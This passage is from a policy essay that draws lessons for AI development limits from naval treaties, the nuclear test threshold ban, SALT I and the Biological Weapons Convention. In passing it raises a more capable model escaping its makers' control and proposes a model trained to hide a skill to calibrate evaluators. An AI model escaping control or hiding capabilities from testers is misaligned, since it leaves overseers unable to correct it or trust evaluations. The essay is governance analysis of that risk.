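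The same wait has a larger effect when development is faster. If AI cut Northgate's building time to 30 days, a 60-day wait would reduce its output from about 12 models a year to four. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the effect would be smaller in practice.

If the law required a wait between models, developers could still make each model a bigger improvement on the last. Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same worry about limits on pretraining, since companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train. Developers could also describe a new model as an update to an old one, so the law would have to define how much a model can change before the wait applies.

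## What arms-control treaties show

Governments have tried to keep common limits on fast-changing weapons for about a century. Some of their treaties failed, and those failures are useful to study because the archives now show what each side knew and hid.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building or planning warships that strained their budgets. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) says Britain could not afford to continue the race, "nor could it afford to stop if others went on". A navy that would gladly stop building if its rivals did is in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where a shared limit can work without much enforcement.

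In February 1922, five powers agreed in Washington that no battleship or similar large warship would exceed 35,000 tons. They also capped the total tonnage of these ships at 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. They scrapped dozens of ships and built very few new battleships for the next ten years, which no navy would have done alone.

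The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies had been building light cruisers with 6-inch guns. After the treaty they built cruisers as large and heavily armed as it allowed, because a smaller ship might have to fight one of that size. In 1927 the magazine Time counted 14 of these "super-cruisers" in Britain, four in Japan, three in France, and two each in Italy and the United States. A conference in Geneva that year failed to limit their number, and Hall (1982) describes relations between Britain and the United States afterwards as at their lowest point. The three largest navies did not cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930.

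Countries had moved their competition to the ships that the first treaty left free. Anthropic fears that AI developers would similarly shift to reinforcement learning if they limited only pretraining. Countries had also built ships up to the size limit, much as Nvidia later designed chips to fall just within American export limits.

### The escalator clause

By 1936 Japan had walked out of the naval talks. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without it, but wanted to be free to respond if Japan built bigger ships. Article 25 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), known as the escalator clause, is probably the closest precedent for a commitment that depends on what competitors do. The table compares it with OpenAI's adjustment clause.

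| | Naval treaty of 1936 | OpenAI's framework of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause | An outsider authorizes, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Notice | To the other parties, with the exact change and the reasons | To the public |
| Delay | Three months, during which the parties try to keep the change small | No fixed period |
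| How far the party may go | As far as it considers necessary for its security | Only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and never down to the other developer's level |
| Who else may relax | Every party | Nobody, since only OpenAI has made the promise |

OpenAI's clause is stricter about how far the company may go, but the naval clause gave rivals time to talk before anyone acted. The treaty also required each navy to announce its building program every year and describe each major ship at least four months before starting work on it.

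The parties had to use the clause within two years. Japan refused to accept a limit of 14 inches on battleship guns, so the limit rose to 16 inches, as the treaty provided. In February 1938 Japan also refused to give information about the ships it was building. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that France had warned its partners about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty and said it could not confirm that Japan was building oversized ships. The American secretary of state, Hull (1938), also admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such ships. He still wanted to invoke the clause, because Japan's secrecy itself affected American security, and he did not want any new upper limit.

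On June 30, 1938, the three powers set a limit of 45,000 tons, 29 percent above the old one. According to Hansard (1938), the record of Britain's Parliament, Britain had wanted a lower limit, but this was the lowest on which the parties could agree. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would too. Northgate could likewise accept a loose common rule and keep a stricter one of its own. But other navies did not follow Britain's example. Germany, which had accepted the 45,000-ton limit, renounced its naval agreement with Britain in April 1939 and began a larger battleship that summer.

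The suspicions about Japan were correct. In November 1937 it had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and it hid the ship's true size throughout the war. If the Americans had waited for proof, they would have kept to the old limit until the fighting started. Northgate might wait just as long for the "strong evidence" about rivals that Anthropic's commitments require.

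Acting without proof had a drawback too, because it gave Japan an excuse to build bigger ships. Japanese naval circles claimed they would have to do so if others exceeded 35,000 tons, according to a news report in *Navy Strength*, although Japan was already building them. They also argued that a weaker navy needs secrecy, and a trailing AI developer could easily say the same. Something similar had happened in 1936, when Britain used an escalator clause in the 1930 treaty to keep extra destroyers. The United States and Japan cited Britain's decision when they did the same, but according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), their real reasons had to do with Japan's plans on the Asian mainland.

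### A threshold of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 resembles a capability threshold more closely, because it set a limit that was hard to check from outside. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow that July. It limited underground nuclear tests, the only kind an earlier treaty still allowed, to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

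The least willing party, the American defense secretary, set the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and the number had little to do with where the danger began. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) report that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, and the American delegation raised its offer before the Soviets had replied to the first one. Seismic stations could have monitored any of the three levels, so van der Vink and Paine conclude that the Americans probably chose 150 because it interfered least with their own weapons program.

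The limit also didn't take effect until 1976, almost two years after the treaty was signed. Until then, both countries could test large warheads, and the United States tested ones two to seven times as powerful as the treaty would allow. The director of a US weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data for the next generation of missiles. If a law gave 18 months' notice of a capability threshold, Northgate could similarly rush to train the models that the law was meant to stop.

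Measuring the explosions led to a much longer dispute. Seismologists estimated a test's power from the waves it sent through the Earth, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, solid rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an equally powerful American one. The Americans knew about this problem. In 1965 they had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a figure of 300 kilotons.

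In 1977 an official American panel conceded that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. It accepted a higher risk of false alarms to be sure of not missing a violation. In the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established and blamed the treaty's weak verification. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) attributed the apparent violations to a failure to allow for geology.

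The second explanation has much better support. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, as did a similar number of American ones. This is roughly what one would expect if both countries were complying, since about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly above it. Van der Vink directed that study, so it does not independently confirm the later article. But scientists at Lawrence Livermore, which designs American warheads, reached the same conclusion.

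The stated uncertainty was a factor of two, so 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country that cheated could not control whether the error made its test look smaller or larger, although officials presented the uncertainty as room to cheat. A 200-kiloton test would measure at or below the 150-kiloton limit about 21 percent of the time, so three such tests would all appear legal less than 1 percent of the time. Using three independent methods would also reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.5.

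METR's range for the pace of progress at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, is similarly wide. So imprecise measurements do not rule out a shared threshold if each developer is judged on a long series of results. But seismologists could calibrate their methods with an explosion of known power. AI testers would need something comparable, such as a model that a neutral body had trained to hide a harmless skill. Testers who failed to find the skill would learn that they were underestimating what models can do.

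In 1988 the two governments jointly measured one test in each country. The Americans favored a method in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten meters from the bomb. At the Nevada test, the cables gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismologists far away estimated 140. American officials replied that the test was clearly below the limit, so this time they were asking for an allowance for error. The treaty's negotiators had anticipated such cases and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

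The countries agreed on new inspection rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. But Van der Vink and Paine write that opponents of a complete test ban used the dispute to delay one. Paine worked for a group that campaigned for such a ban, but a former Pentagon official described the strategy in much the same way. President Jimmy Carter had withdrawn the treaty from the Senate because he feared that a fight over the weak limit would get in the way of a full ban. The two countries carried out almost 500 tests between 1976 and 1990, nearly all of them within the threshold.

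### Counting launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972 with a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. The United States kept 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,618. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that each side would check the other's compliance from outside its territory, mostly with satellites. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but not how many warheads the missile inside carries.

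The United States was already fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Its internal *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) note approvingly that the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing". Replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with a new three-warhead model added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union followed a few years later, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* concludes that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the limits.

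The freeze may still have been better than nothing. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based launchers a year, so another five years at that rate would have meant 1,000 more, many of which could later have carried several warheads too. Limiting only computing power would be the equivalent mistake for AI.

The naval powers had written their escalator into the treaty text. The Soviet Union also tried to add one, by declaring that it could build more submarines if America's allies did, but the United States rejected the claim. The two sides therefore signed with different ideas of when the limit could be exceeded.

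### Biological weapons and the value of acting first

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and limit itself to defensive research. In the statement, reprinted in Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013), he said that intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programs and that he hoped the decision would set an example. The United States did keep its chemical weapons stockpiles so that it could retaliate, but promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first.

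The American renunciation seems to have helped bring about the treaty that followed, though it was not the only cause. The United States could hardly have pressed other countries to give up a weapon it was still producing. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, and Nixon endorsed the proposal's aims. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, but dropped this demand in 1971. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in 1975.

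The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but did not comply with it. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet government secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

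The United States could give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries because it had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little military use for biological ones. Northgate could similarly stop training its models on the details of dangerous pathogens without losing many customers. Giving up its fastest research methods would be much more like giving up nuclear weapons.

Nuclear testing provides two further cases. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Americans declined, and the Soviets resumed after 19 months. In October 1991 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted testing again. This time France joined within six months, and the US Congress imposed a halt later in 1992. In 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although it has never entered into force. The second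 halt met a very different response because the Cold War had ended since the first. A developer that pauses alone takes a similar risk that its rivals are not ready to follow.

### Who makes the comparison

Amodei is one of the most prominent people to compare limits on AI with arms control. In January 2026 he still considered a slowdown essentially impossible because authoritarian states would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*), but by September he was arguing for one. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him on Cold War treaties that capped missiles "while preserving each country's deterrent". He thinks the easiest agreement to reach with rival states would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, followed by tests before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest,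 though he thinks slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

Some experts favor an agreement similar to nuclear arms control to address the worry that a pause would give China the lead, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei's analogy may not hold for deterrence. A country with fewer missiles than its rival can still deter an attack if enough of them would survive a first strike, but a country that is behind in AI may have no such protection. An equal slowdown would also affect the two sides differently. If a Chinese developer is six months behind and everyone's speed halves, it will need a year to reach the level that American developers have today.

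Some critics reject the comparison. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the combustion engine, which spread throughout the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they consider such efforts hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. The Internet Governance Project's objection about enforcement applies to every treaty in this section, but several still restrained powerful states for years.

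The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) prefers analogies with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance rather than arms control, because governments started with narrow, practical measures in those fields. For AI, it suggests tests before release and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. These analogies fit accidents well, but an airline has little to gain from a dangerous aircraft. A developer may gain a decisive lead from a dangerous model, and arms control was designed for that situation.

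### Four differences from weapons

A treaty that binds governments can also restrict private companies, which build most frontier AI. Private shipyards built many warships, and the 1936 treaty barred each country from allowing an oversized ship to be built anywhere in its jurisdiction, even for a foreign customer. It also required each country to report foreign orders. A treaty on AI could cover data centers in the same way, and it would also avoid the antitrust problem.

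The naval powers could promise not to give or sell their warships to foreign navies, and everyone would have noticed a transfer. AI models are much easier to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 27 minutes. A limit on AI models therefore has to apply before anyone can steal or publish the weights. Chips are more like warships, and the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that their specialized supply chain gives governments a good deal of leverage. It also warns that attempts at restraint can do more harm than good.

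Unlike a warhead, an AI model has civilian uses, and the same model can help a biologist find a drug and a terrorist make a weapon. But nuclear explosives were once put to civilian use too, and the Soviet Union set off more than 100 of them for purposes such as digging canals and storing gas. A country could have disguised weapons tests as engineering projects, so a second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the 150-kiloton limit to peaceful explosions as well. Developers could likewise refuse to exempt models that they describe as purely scientific. This would cost far more than the limit on peaceful explosions did, because AI is a much larger industry.

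The last difference is the most serious. The treaty limits kept rivals roughly in balance and saved them money, so almost any number would do if everyone accepted it. Nobody thought that battleships became unsafe somewhere between 34,000 and 36,000 tons. A capability threshold is supposed to stop a model before it can cause a catastrophe, and one chosen for convenience may be set too high to do that. A slightly more capable model might also be more likely to escape its makers' control, whereas a 160-kiloton nuclear test was no more likely to do so than a 140-kiloton one. The treaties are therefore better precedents for a speed limit than for a capability threshold, because a speed limit doesn't require anyone to know where the danger begins.

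### Which lessons carry over

Developers could borrow the escalator clause with a few changes. The agreement could treat a rival's refusal to admit evaluators as a trigger in itself, so that no developer would have to claim proof it lacked, as the Americans nearly did in 1938. Each use of the clause should permit only a limited step. The waiting period would also have to be shorter. Three months was about a twelfth of the time it took to build a battleship, and a twelfth of a four-month development cycle is ten days. That leaves very little time to negotiate, so the parties would have to agree on the permitted step in advance.

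A common threshold should also apply from the day the parties announce it, at least to training runs that have not started. Otherwise they may repeat the rush of 1974 to 1976. The threshold should cover every important route to a dangerous capability, or the parties should meet often enough to add the routes they missed. AI developers would have less time than the eight years the naval powers took to close the gap for cruisers.

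The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of agreeing on a strict ban and leaving inspection for later. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed roughly the reverse for nuclear tests. Countries would start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, build a network able to monitor 1 or 2 kilotons, and lower the limit as they gained experience. Developers could likewise start with a threshold that outsiders can already judge, while giving evaluators the access they would need for a stricter one. After what happened to the test ban, developers would be wise to include the date of the first tightening in the original text.
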